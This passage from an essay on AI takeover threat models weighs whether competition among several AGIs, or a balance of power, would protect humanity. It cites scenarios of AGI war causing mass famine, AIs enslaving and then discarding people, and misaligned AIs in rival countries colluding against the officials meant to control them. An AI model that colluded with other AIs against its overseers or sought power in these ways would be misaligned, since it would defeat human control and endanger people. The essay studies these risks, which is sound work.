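The blogger points out that all AIs share this dependence on electricity, and that humanity lived without it for thousands of years. But far fewer people were alive then. In Zweibelson's scenario, the war between AGIs returns people to seventeenth-century conditions. The world then had roughly 600 million people, compared with more than eight billion today. If people could produce and distribute only as much food as they did in that century, most of them would die, which would be one of the worst disasters in history even if no AI had taken over.

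Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of AI conflict, especially if the AIs fought a long war that none could win. They tentatively conclude that several AIs would still be safer than one. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 10% chance of doing well under a single AGI, and that under several AGIs they have a 30% chance if there is no lasting war and no chance if there is one. Several AGIs are then safer if the chance of a lasting war is below two-thirds.

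In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) also concludes that competition is probably safer for people than rule by a single AI. But in Wu's worst case, AIs first use people as slaves, then stop needing them and don't care whether famine or disease wipes them out.

A short war could do less harm. An AI that saw it was losing might surrender in return for a small share of what both sides wanted, before either destroyed much. AIs might also fight mainly through hacking and leave most of the physical world intact. But people would have little influence over whether the AIs fought that way.

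### Whether a balance of power would protect people

Many companies and governments are likely to have powerful AIs, so if one AI tried to take over, the others might stop it. This is a reasonable argument against some fears about AI, such as the fear that one company's system will suddenly control everything.

The usual reply is that the number of organisations that own the AIs matters less than whether the AIs would side with each other against people. If they would, spreading them among a hundred companies would make little difference, because the important comparison would be between their combined strength and humanity's.

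*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* answers a version of this argument in which hundreds of millions of AIs, supposedly doing scientific research, turn on their employers. It says the scenario leaves out the intense competition likely between countries over territory, raw materials and computing power. Some governments might see a world with one dominant AI power as almost a threat to their existence. They would have strong reasons to guard against a rival's AIs, and perhaps to keep their own AIs from sharing information with the rival's.

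That would make an alliance harder to arrange, and people might discover it sooner. But a misaligned AI would not necessarily share its government's hatred of a rival country. The Chinese and American AIs might have more in common with each other than with the officials meant to control them. Rivalry could also lead each government to give its AIs more weapons and more freedom to act, for fear of falling behind.

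The number of AIs is a poor guide to how well power is balanced. A hundred million copies of one model could behave as a single party. If three companies supplied almost all the world's AI, there might be only three parties, and an agreement among three is much easier to reach than one among millions.

Even a lasting balance of power among AIs might not protect anyone else. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary of letting any one of them grow too strong. They kept a rough balance by each taking parts of Poland, and by 1795 they had divided all of it.
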